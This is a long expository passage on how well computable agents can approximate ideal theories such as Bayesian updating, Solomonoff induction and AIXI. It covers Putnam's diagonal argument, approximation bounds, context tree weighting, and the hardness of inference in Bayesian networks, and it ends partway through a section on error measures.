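# Approximating ideal theories of agency: which guarantees survive in agents with limited computation

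## What ideal theories of agency promise and what it means to approximate them

An ideal theory of agency is a formal account of how an agent should believe or act that ignores some or all limits on computation. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed several. In the best known, the agent holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. These theories are appealing because they come with guarantees, which are proved statements about how an agent that follows the theory will perform or behave under stated assumptions. No physical agent can follow these theories exactly, an objection that the economist Herbert Simon pressed against the perfectly rational agents of economics from the 1950s on. People and machines can only approximate them, and a proof about an ideal agent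 does not automatically apply to one that only approximates it.

### Belief, choice and a prior over worlds

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, its hypothesis class, and gives each one a probability before any data arrive. These starting probabilities are its prior. When data $d$ come in, Bayes' rule fixes the new probability of each hypothesis $h$:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

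Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$, and $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data $d$ if $h is true$. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis $h'$ in the class and makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a device prints ones and zeros, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the device always prints 1 or that it tosses a fair coin for each symbol. Three 1s in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so after seeing them the agent gives the first probability 8/9 and the second 1/9. It predicts the next symbol using the mixture, which is the average of the predictions of all hypotheses in the class, weighted by their new probabilities, rather than using the likelier hypothesis alone. The probability of another 1 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

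An agent that maximizes expected utility uses those probabilities to choose between options. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the agent is offered a bet in which it gains 1 unit of utility if the device prints another 1 and loses 10 units if the device prints a 0. The bet's expected utility is 17/18 − 10/18 = 7/18, so the agent accepts. If the possible loss rises to 20 units, the total falls to −3/18 and the agent declines.

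For an agent that acts many times over, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applies the same rule to whole courses of conduct:

$$V^{p}_{\mu}=\sum_{q}\mu(q)\,V^{pq},\qquad p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}V^{p}_{\mu}$$

A policy $p$ is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far, and $q$ is one possible environment. $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that the policy collects in that environment over the agent's lifetime, $\mu(q)$ is the probability of the environment, and $p^{*}$ is the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter claims no novelty for this step, which restates standard decision theory and has the limitation of assuming that $\mu$ is known.

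Bayes' rule does not help with that, because it revises probabilities and leaves open where they start. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a prior that would serve for any source of data a computer could simulate. For a string of symbols $x$ it is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

In this formula, $p$ is a computer program written in bits, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. The condition $U(p)=x*$ selects the programs whose output begins with $x$, excluding those that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. Since $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine given random bits will produce output beginning with $x$. A string of a million 1s has a short program, so its probability is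 fairly high, while a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is almost zero. The agent predicts that a 1 will come after $x$ with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$.

Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals a mixture over all semicomputable data sources, weighted towards those with short programs. A source is semicomputable if a program can produce ever better lower bounds on its probabilities. The Solomonoff prior therefore extends the coin example above from two guesses to every program. Its values depend on the choice of $U$, but only up to a constant factor, because one universal machine can imitate another with an interpreter of fixed size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice may still matter in practice.

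### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins the three parts into one agent. It interacts with its environment in cycles: it acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice in cycle $k$ in a single line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

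- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle $k$; the bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is all the reward still to come.
- $q$ is a program that serves as a candidate environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U(q,a_1..a_m)$ is what the universal machine prints when it runs $q$ on the agent's actions.
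- The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that print exactly the observations and rewards in question, both the ones already received and the imagined future ones.
- Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might return, each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the maximum.

The last sum on the right is the Solomonoff prior with actions added. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history from this sum. The formula alternates between maximising and averaging because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next, much as a chess player plans a reply to each possible move by the opponent. Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula does not divide by a normalising sum, because that sum is the same for every candidate action and so cannot change which one is chosen.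 AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration, because its planning already accounts for how useful information raises the reward it can expect later.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. A quantity is computable if a program can produce it to any requested accuracy and then stop. Limit-computability is a weaker property, which requires only that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the quantity, even if nothing indicates when they are close. The Solomonoff prior is limit-computable. A machine can run all programs in parallel, a few more steps of each at a time, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a new program prints something that begins with $x$. The total climbs towards $M(x)$, but we can't tell how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still add a large amount.

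### Four routes to an approximation

The simplest approximation is to stop computing the running total when time runs out and use the latest answer. Genewein and colleagues report that similar algorithms can approach AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

A designer can also shrink the hypothesis class until the sums become manageable. According to Hutter's overview, a direct brute-force version of AIXI is feasible in repeated two-player games with two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a less drastic change that gives less weight to hypotheses that take long to compute. It restores computability but, as Genewein and colleagues say, is still not practical. The drawback of a smaller class is misspecification, the case in which the true world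 is outside it. A proof that assumes the truth is among the hypotheses then does not apply to the agent's actual situation.

Sampling keeps the large class and replaces the full sum with an average over random draws. A Monte Carlo version of AIXI from 2008 draws programs at random with the probabilities Solomonoff's prior gives them. A 40-bit program turns up about once in $2^{40}$ draws, roughly a trillion, so if the true environment needs a program that long, a modest sample will almost certainly miss it.

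The newest approach is to train a system to imitate the ideal. If a designer draws many data sources at random from a prior and trains a model to assign high probability to the next symbol (by minimising its average logarithmic loss), the predictions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those of the Bayesian mixture over the sources. The work of inference is done during training, so the model doesn't have to sum over hypotheses for each prediction. Genewein and colleagues write that this method could in principle reach the universal ideal, and that training large language models on internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of this kind. The result about lowest loss applies to a perfectly trained model, and how close a real model comes is an empirical question.

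Working systems mix these routes. MC-AIXI-CTW predicts with a method from data compression, which shrinks the class, and plans with a sampling search. In 2012 Hutter considered it the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI so far. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results are good evidence that the design works on small games, but they leave open which of AIXI's guarantees the smaller agent keeps.

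### Near the ideal or nearly ideal

An approximation can be close to the ideal in two senses. Its output may be near the ideal's output, for instance when all its probabilities are within 0.01 of the exact ones. Or it may nearly have the property that made the ideal attractive, for instance by earning almost the highest possible expected reward. An approximation can be close in one sense and very far off in the other, as an example from game theory shows.

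In a game, each player chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available move. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by changing their own strategy alone. They form an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε (a small number) in this way. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that an ε-equilibrium with an extremely small ε can still be as far from every exact equilibrium as probabilities allow.

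Their construction starts from the number $t=1/2^{2^m}$, which takes only $m$ repeated squarings of 1/2 to compute and is already smaller than $10^{-308}$ when $m=10$. They build a three-player game with exactly one equilibrium, in which the first player chooses move 1 with probability $t/K$ and move 2 with probability $2t/K$, for some scaling constant $K$. Then they add a fourth player, who receives 1 for choosing the same number as the first player and 0 otherwise, and whose choice affects nobody else's payoff. The fourth player's expected payoff is $2t/K$ from move 2 and only $t/K$ from move 1, so in the one exact equilibrium they choose 2 with certainty. If they choose 1 with certainty instead, their expected payoff falls by $t/K$, which is less than $t$, and the other three players still have no reason to change. The result is an ε-equilibrium with ε below $t$ in which one player does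 the opposite of what the exact equilibrium requires.

Conversely, strategies close enough to an exact equilibrium always form an ε-equilibrium, because payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities.

*"Almost" implies "near"* (Anderson, 1986) seems to contradict this. It shows that any object that almost satisfies a property stated in a certain formal language is near one that satisfies it exactly. Anderson's examples include economic equilibria and the fixed points (inputs that a function returns unchanged) used in Nash's existence proof. Etessami and Yannakakis explain that both results are true because Anderson's theorem applies to one function at a time. For any single game, some ε is small enough to force every ε-equilibrium close to an exact one. But the theorem gives no bound on how small ε must be as games get bigger, so it can be useless for judging what a computer can reach. In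 the family above, ε shrinks so fast that writing it down takes exponentially many digits relative to the size of the game. With only two players, an ε whose number of digits grows polynomially with the size of the game and the precision wanted is always small enough.

The two kinds of closeness also differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding an ε-equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. Finding a point near an exact equilibrium in a game with three or more players is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. Computer scientists have wondered since the 1970s whether answers to even that problem can be checked quickly.

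Which kind of closeness matters depends on what the approximation is for. A player who cares only about payoff loses almost nothing in the fourth player's position, but an observer who computes an ε-equilibrium to predict the players may get the fourth player's move completely wrong. In other problems, almost satisfying the defining condition is useless. Etessami and Yannakakis give the example of the probability that a branching population dies out, which is the solution of an equation. A number that almost solves the equation is easy to find but may be no guide to the probability. An approximation of AIXI may likewise earn nearly as much expected reward while taking quite different actions, so anyone who predicts its behavior from the ideal formula is assuming that its actions are also close to AIXI's.

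### When a guarantee holds, and against whom

Some guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they hold in the limit of unlimited time or data and give no bound at any finite time. Hutter cites one for a variant of AIXI, which in the limit accumulates as much reward as an agent that fully knew the environment from the start. An agent could perform badly for its first thousand years and still meet such a guarantee.

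Prediction allows a firmer guarantee. Suppose each hypothesis names the next symbol, and the agent always predicts the symbol with the larger share of the surviving weight behind it. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, while the true hypothesis keeps its own. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, the agent can make at most nine mistakes. With weights of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the maximum is $\ell(q)$, the length of the true program in bits. This bound applies from the first prediction onwards, but an approximation that never reaches the true program loses it, because the bound depends on the true program's weight surviving.

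Guarantees also differ in which competing agents they cover. AIXI's best-known guarantee is that no agent, however much computation it has, achieves a higher expected reward when the average is taken over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Genewein and colleagues stress that this does not mean AIXI earns the most in every environment, and an agent built for one environment can easily beat it there.

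A limited machine can hardly match every rival, but it can aim to match those in a stated class. Hutter designed AIXItl to be superior, by his measure of intelligence, to any other agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most time $t$. Its computing time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, $2^{l}$ already exceeds $10^{30}$. The guarantee survives the move from an incomputable agent to a computable one, but only against a narrower class of rivals, and in 2012 Hutter still described the result as computationally intractable.

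## Prediction: which guarantees of universal induction a computer can keep

The limit of nine mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses holds only if every hypothesis predicts a definite next symbol and one of them is true. A more general guarantee also covers hypotheses that only give probabilities, and it holds on every possible sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true. Much of the case for ideal induction rests on this guarantee. Whether a computer can keep it depends on which hypotheses go into the mixture.

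### A bound that holds on every sequence

The guarantee concerns logarithmic loss. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that then appeared, its loss on that symbol is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain, 1 bit if $p$ was 1/2, and 2 bits if $p$ was 1/4. The probability $P(x)$ that a predictor gives a whole sequence $x$ is the product of the probabilities it gives the symbols in turn, so its total loss on $x$ is $-\log_2 P(x)$. The regret of one predictor against another is its total loss minus the other's.

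Let $\xi$ be a mixture of predictors $\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots$ with positive weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every member $i$ and every sequence $x$

$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

This property is dominance: the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each member gives it. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides yields

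$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss and the first term on the right is the member's, so the regret is at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$. If a member has weight $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than that member on any sequence. This averages to at most 0.01 bit per prediction over 1,000 predictions and 0.00001 over a million.

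Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats this as a kind of optimality, because the mixture does well whenever any of its members does. If the data come from one of the members, the mixture's probabilities also converge quickly to the true ones, with probability 1. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all predictions, have an expected total of at most $\ln(1/w)$ for a source of weight $w$. This follows from inequalities that Li and Teng (2026) collect in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. For a weight of $2^{-10}$, this bound is about 6.9, even if the sequence never ends.

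The next step is to put every computable predictor into the mixture. We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can give each computable predictor a positive weight. The mixture's regret against any computable predictor is then at most a constant. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computer can run this mixture.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a program to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His argument works against any computable predictor $p$ of zeros and ones:

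1. Ask $p$ for its probabilities for the first symbol, and write down the symbol to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. If there is a tie, write 0.
2. Give $p$ the sequence so far, ask for its probabilities for the next symbol, and again write down the one with probability 1/2 or less.
3. Repeat this for ever. Since $p$ is computable, the whole procedure is a program, and the sequence it writes is computable.
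4. On this sequence $p$ loses at least 1 bit at every step. A predictor that simply runs the program loses nothing, so after $n$ symbols the regret of $p$ is at least $n$ bits.

(A program may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can compute the probability to within 0.005 and act on that, and $p$ then still loses at least 0.98 bits per symbol.)

The sequence on which a predictor fails can be very simple. For example, suppose a predictor only counts symbols, and after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones it assigns probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next symbol being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the procedure writes 0. The probability is now 1/4, so the procedure writes 1, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence 010101…, which the predictor never learns.

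Adding the diagonal sequence to the mixture only produces another computable predictor, and the same procedure generates a new sequence on which that predictor fails. Therefore, no computable predictor can dominate all computable predictors. Suppose a computable mixture gave the program for its own diagonal sequence a weight of $2^{-100}$. Dominance would keep the probability that the mixture assigns to the sequence at or above $2^{-100}$ forever, but the construction at least halves that probability with every symbol, so it is below $2^{-100}$ after 101 symbols.

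### How far from computable Solomonoff's prior is

The Solomonoff prior $M$, in the version Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, was an attempt to avoid this obstacle. It mixes a wider class, the semicomputable sources, which includes programs that print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing more. Because of these programs, the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than the probability of $x$. The benefit, as Sterkenburg explains, is that a program can list the whole class, and the mixture is itself a member. Putnam's contradiction does not arise for this class, because a procedure that can only bound $M$ from below cannot always determine which symbol is less likely under $M$.

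The contradiction returns when someone uses $M$ to predict. The probability that a 1 comes after $x$ is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a computer approaches both numbers from below. Suppose the running totals are 0.02 for $M(x1)$ and 0.04 for $M(x)$, which gives a prediction of 0.5. A new program that prints $x0$ might add 0.04 to the total for $M(x)$ only, which lowers the prediction to 0.25. Another that prints $x1$ might then add 0.04 to both totals, which raises the prediction to 0.5 again. The ratio can therefore rise or fall at any time, even though each total can only grow.

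Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this is unavoidable, because the predictions are limit-computable and no better. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose a program could bound the predicted probability of a 1 from below as closely as one likes. It could then print 1s until the bound passed 1/2, print a 0, and repeat. The bound would always pass 1/2 eventually, because the predictor has to learn an endless run of 1s, which is a computable continuation. The output would be a computable sequence on which the predictor favored the wrong symbol infinitely often, contrary to its guarantee of convergence. This argument doesn't rule out limit-computable predictions, because an estimate that is above 1/2 now may fall below it later.

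One might hope to repair $M$ by removing its defects. Leike and Hutter worked out what the repairs cost for four versions of the prior:

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows it |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ as Solomonoff defined it | semicomputable | limit-computable |
| $M$, rescaled at each step so that probabilities add up to one | limit-computable | limit-computable |
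| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |
| $M$ without those programs, rescaled | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

None of the four is computable. Rescaling never lowers a probability, so it preserves dominance, but the resulting prior is no longer semicomputable. Removing the programs that stop printing makes the probabilities much harder to compute, though it looks like a cleaner repair. Whether a program prints for ever depends on infinitely many future steps, and in general no ordinary computer can even converge to the resulting probabilities. Leike and Hutter proved the negative results in the last two rows for specially constructed universal machines. They propose limit-computability as a minimum requirement for any ideal model, since a theoretical answer is useless if no ordinary machine can approximate it.

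### The moment of stopping

A computer can give a provisional version of Solomonoff's prediction at any moment, but someone who has to predict the next symbol must stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg asks how they decide when to stop.

Suppose a program could apply the rule for stopping the approximation. The rule might be to stop after an hour, when the answer has moved by less than 0.001 over the last billion steps, or after $2^t$ steps for the $t$-th prediction. The approximation and the rule then form one computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no program could apply the rule, a computer cannot make the predictions, just as it cannot compute the ideal. A machine that has to answer therefore loses the universal guarantee, however long its time limit.

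Sterkenburg also shows that moving to a higher level of computability does not help. If one accepted limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looked for the best among them, Putnam's original argument would apply again with a halting oracle added (an imaginary device that reports whether a program ever stops). Together, the two diagonal arguments rule out this approach at every such level.

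It is less clear how much the loss matters in practice. Putnam's procedure runs the predictor once for every symbol it writes, so if the predictor takes a year per symbol, the procedure takes even longer. A sequence that takes this long to produce is arguably unlikely to occur in nature, but the procedure can also construct sequences that have much faster programs, as it did with 010101… for the counting predictor. The argument proves that the predictor fails on some sequence, but it doesn't establish how simple the simplest such sequence is.

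### Two approximations that never agree

The choice of universal machine $U$ makes the loss more serious. Different machines give different priors, so after the same run of zeros one Solomonoff prior may predict another zero while a second predicts a one. Defenders answer that the difference disappears with data. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, meaning that their probabilities differ by at most a constant factor. By a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event therefore shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data, except on a set of sequences to which the priors give probability zero.

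Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this answer is incompatible with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. The theorem requires the two priors to give positive probability to the same events. By Putnam's argument, each computable predictor gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, and one predictor $p'$ can give positive probability to the sequence that another predictor $p$ rules out. In that case the theorem no longer applies, and a later result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart shows that $p'$ must also give positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two predictors towards complete disagreement.

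An extension of one of Neth's examples shows how two predictors can disagree permanently. The first predictor treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin. The second gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to a source that prints only zeros. After 20 zeros, the second predictor assigns a probability above 99.999% to every later symbol being zero. The first assigns that event probability zero, however many zeros it has seen. Before any data arrive, the second predictor assigns probability 1/2 to this permanent disagreement.

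So a defender of Solomonoff's theory can appeal to convergence or to computable approximation, but not both. Neth considers accepting only approximations that agree on what is possible. These would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of substantive assumption about the world that a universal prior was supposed to avoid. He also considers the reply that an agent could hold an exact Solomonoff prior and use approximations only to report it. Neth concedes that this would solve the problem, but he doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior.

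Neth's result shows only that reasonable approximations are not guaranteed to agree. If both mixtures include the source of the data, their predictions converge to the true probabilities and therefore to each other. They can disagree indefinitely only if at least one mixture leaves out the source. This may be rare for two approximations with large, overlapping classes of sources, though neither guarantees that it won't happen.

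### Is the ideal a gold standard?

Solomonoff replied to such objections in 1997 by calling his probability a "gold standard" for systems of induction, which real systems should approach even though none can reach it. On this view it's enough that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) puts it. Such a standard is useful if a predictor close to the ideal also predicts nearly as well.

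Li and Teng tested that condition mathematically. They measure the distance between an exact mixture and an approximation by a gap $\eta$, the number of extra bits that the approximation loses in total, on average, when the data come from the mixture itself. In a source of weight $w$, the exact mixture has a total squared error of order $\log(1/w)$. The corresponding bound for the approximation is

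$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where the constant in front is about 1.1. Suppose the gap is one hundredth of a bit. For a source of weight $2^{-10}$, the two terms in the bracket are 10 and about 10, so the approximation roughly doubles the bound. For a source of weight $2^{-30}$ they are 30 and about 10.7 million.

Li and Teng construct approximations that really are as bad as the second number suggests, so it does not come from a loose proof. They take a source that prints one fixed sequence and choose a beginning of that sequence to which the mixture gives only a tiny probability $q$. After that beginning, they replace the next $N$ predictions along the sequence with coin tosses. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit, but only in the rare case that the beginning occurs, so the gap is at most $qN$. With $q=2^{-30}$ and a gap of one hundredth of a bit,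 they can spoil more than ten million predictions. Anyone who uses the approximation on that source encounters all of the spoiled predictions, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. For the universal mixture, they prove that infinitely many sources allow damage on this scale.

The extra error is much smaller on average. If the source is drawn at random with the mixture's weights as probabilities, the average extra error is only of order $\eta$. The extra error on a source of weight $w$ may be of order $\eta/w$, but that source comes up with probability $w$, so the two factors of $w$ cancel. Li and Teng also show that if the probabilities differ from the weights, but no source is more than $C$ times as likely as its weight, the average extra error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. The gold standard therefore works for someone who expects typical sources and can tolerate failure on rare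 ones, but it gives little protection if they need good predictions for a particular unusual source.

If a predictor's gap to the universal mixture is finite, Li and Teng's bound on its total error is finite for every computable source. But every computable predictor has infinite total error on its own diagonal sequence, which is also computable, because each prediction there adds about 1/2 or more. So no computable predictor has a finite gap to the universal mixture over an unlimited sequence. The gap may be small for the first thousand or million symbols, but it eventually grows past any limit.

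Calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal is not very informative on its own because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor qualifies under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. Measuring the gap between the predictor and a named mixture over a stated number of symbols is much more informative, and for smaller mixtures the gap can be zero.

### Context tree weighting

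The proof of the regret bound does not depend on the size of the class. It works for a mixture of all programs and also for a mixture of two predictors, where the regret against the better one is at most 1 bit. A computer can keep the guarantee if it can calculate the mixture, but a class large enough to be interesting usually has too many members to run one by one.

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995 as a method of data compression, avoids this problem for a large class of sources with limited memory. Each source is a suffix tree, in which the most recent symbols determine the probability of the next one. One such tree has three contexts: the last symbol was 1, the last two were 10, or the last two were 00. Each context has its own probability of a 1. If the probability for 10 is 0.3, then after 1110 the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.3. A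 maximum depth $D$ limits how many symbols a context can contain.

In its review of the method, *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives the number of possible trees as 2 at depth 1, 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5. Each additional level of depth squares the number and adds one, so depth 10 allows more than $10^{180}$ trees. The mixture covers all of these trees and, for each tree, all possible values of the probabilities in its contexts.

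The method handles the unknown probabilities with the counting rule from Putnam's argument above, known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. It keeps a separate count of zeros and ones for every context $c$ of up to $D$ symbols. Let $K(c)$ be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the symbols that have appeared directly after $c$. The method then combines the counts as follows:

$$P(c)=\tfrac12\,K(c)+\tfrac12\,P(0c)\,P(1c)$$

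Here $0c$ and $1c$ are the contexts that reach one symbol further back than $c$. The first half of the weight goes to the hypothesis that nothing before $c$ matters. The other half goes to the hypothesis that the symbol before $c$ matters, which splits the data after $c$ into two separate streams whose probabilities multiply. At the maximum depth the context cannot be extended, so $P(c)=K(c)$. The value of $P$ for the empty context is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data.

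Multiplication saves the computer from summing over every tree separately. With depth 5, $P(0c)$ and $P(1c)$ at the top of the tree are each a sum over 677 smaller trees. Multiplying the two sums covers all 677 × 677 combinations in one step, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ covers four products. A new symbol changes the counts in only one context of each length, so the computer applies the rule $D+1$ times per symbol. With depth 10, 11 small calculations per symbol give the exact mixture over more than $10^{180}$ trees.

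The sequence 010101…, on which the counting rule fails, illustrates the method. With depth 1 and the first 0 as the starting context, the counting rule alone assigns the next eight symbols, four zeros and four ones, a probability of about 0.001. The tree with memory counts the symbols that follow a 0 separately from those that follow a 1. Each of these two streams consists of four identical symbols and has probability 0.273, so their product is 0.075. The mixture averages the probabilities from the counting rule and the tree, which gives about 0.038, and 98.6% of that comes from the tree. The mixture then predicts that the next symbol will be 1 with probability 0.89, while the counting rule still gives 0.5.

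The regret bound has the same origin as before. Each tree $S$ has weight $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the length of a simple code that describes its shape, with longer codes for larger trees. By dominance, the mixture loses at most $\Gamma(S)$ bits for not knowing the shape. It also loses some bits for not knowing the probabilities in the tree's contexts. If the tree has $|S|$ contexts and the sequence has $n\ge|S|$ symbols, the total regret is at most

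$$\Gamma(S)+\frac{|S|}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+|S|$$

The bound holds for every sequence and every tree in the class, with any probabilities in the tree's contexts. The code for the three-context tree above takes 5 bits when the maximum depth is 3. The bound on regret is then about 20.6 bits over 1,000 symbols, or 0.02 bit per prediction. Over a million symbols it is about 35.5 bits, or 0.00004 bit per prediction.

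*On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) reports that the extra loss of context tree weighting approaches a lower limit that Jorma Rissanen proved for this class of sources, so no method could do much better on it. Context tree weighting is still used to build predictors, as in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), and it is the predictor in the game-playing agent MC-AIXI-CTW.

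However, the guarantee compares context tree weighting only with suffix trees. Because the method is computable, Putnam's procedure produces a sequence on which it fails. The binary digits of π are a more familiar example. A short program can print them, but as far as anyone can tell, no suffix tree predicts them better than guessing would. The regret bound still holds on those digits, but it is of little use there.

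Ordinary weighting is only guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best single model, which is a weak standard if the source changes partway through. Veness and colleagues also analyze a mixture over all ways of switching between models from one symbol to the next. With $N$ models and $n$ symbols, its regret against the best sequence of models with $m$ switches is at most $(m+1)(\log_2 N+\log_2 n)$ bits, or about 22 bits for two models, 1,000 symbols and one switch. Computing the mixture directly would need $N^n$ additions, but their algorithm takes time proportional to $nN$. They then replaced weighting with switching inside the context tree, which let them mix over a strictly larger class in the same order of time. The resulting method compressed the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files, consistently better than the original.

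## The cost of inference: when approximating is as hard as computing exactly

Context tree weighting can compute its mixture exactly because every split in a tree divides the data into separate streams. Most models of the world lack this structure. A model of human disease may contain hundreds of variables that affect one another along many paths, and working out what it implies about one patient can take far too long. A theorem from 1993 shows that computing an approximate answer is, in general, no easier.

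### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a compact description of how uncertain variables depend on one another. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. An arrow in the diagram from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The table for each variable gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

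$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

A Bayesian network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 800 numbers in its conditional probability tables. Listing the probability of every complete state would require $2^{100}$ numbers, more than $10^{30}$.

Inference means computing the probability of a hypothesis $h$ given evidence $e$, which is $P(h,e)/P(e)$. Suppose 10% of patients have influenza and, independently, 5% have a throat infection. Fever has both illnesses as parents. Its probability is 0.02 with neither illness, 0.8 with influenza alone, 0.6 with a throat infection alone and 0.9 with both. Adding up the four cases gives fever a probability of 0.1246, of which 0.0805 comes from the two cases with influenza. The probability of influenza given fever is therefore about 0.65. With 30 possible illnesses, the same method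 would add up more than a billion cases. Better algorithms reorganize the sum to avoid visiting every case, but the time saved depends on the diagram.

### Exact inference and satisfiability

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking one assignment is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such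 algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a logical formula. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout (2016) uses the example $\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\wedge\neg x_3$, which is true only if all three variables are false. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss in the network. Each connective becomes a further variable, whose probability table uses only zeros and ones to reproduce the rule for "and", "or" or "not". One of the eight possible assignments makes the formula true, so the variable for the whole formula is true with probability 1/8. With $n$ variables, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments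 divided by $2^n$. It is zero only when the formula cannot be satisfied, so an algorithm that computed it exactly would also decide satisfiability.

### Absolute and relative error

An estimate of a probability $p$ has absolute error at most $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p-\varepsilon$ and $p+\varepsilon$. It has relative error at most $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $p(1+\varepsilon)$. If $p$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, any estimate up to 0.101 meets the first condition, but only estimates between about 0.0009 and 0.0011 meet the second.

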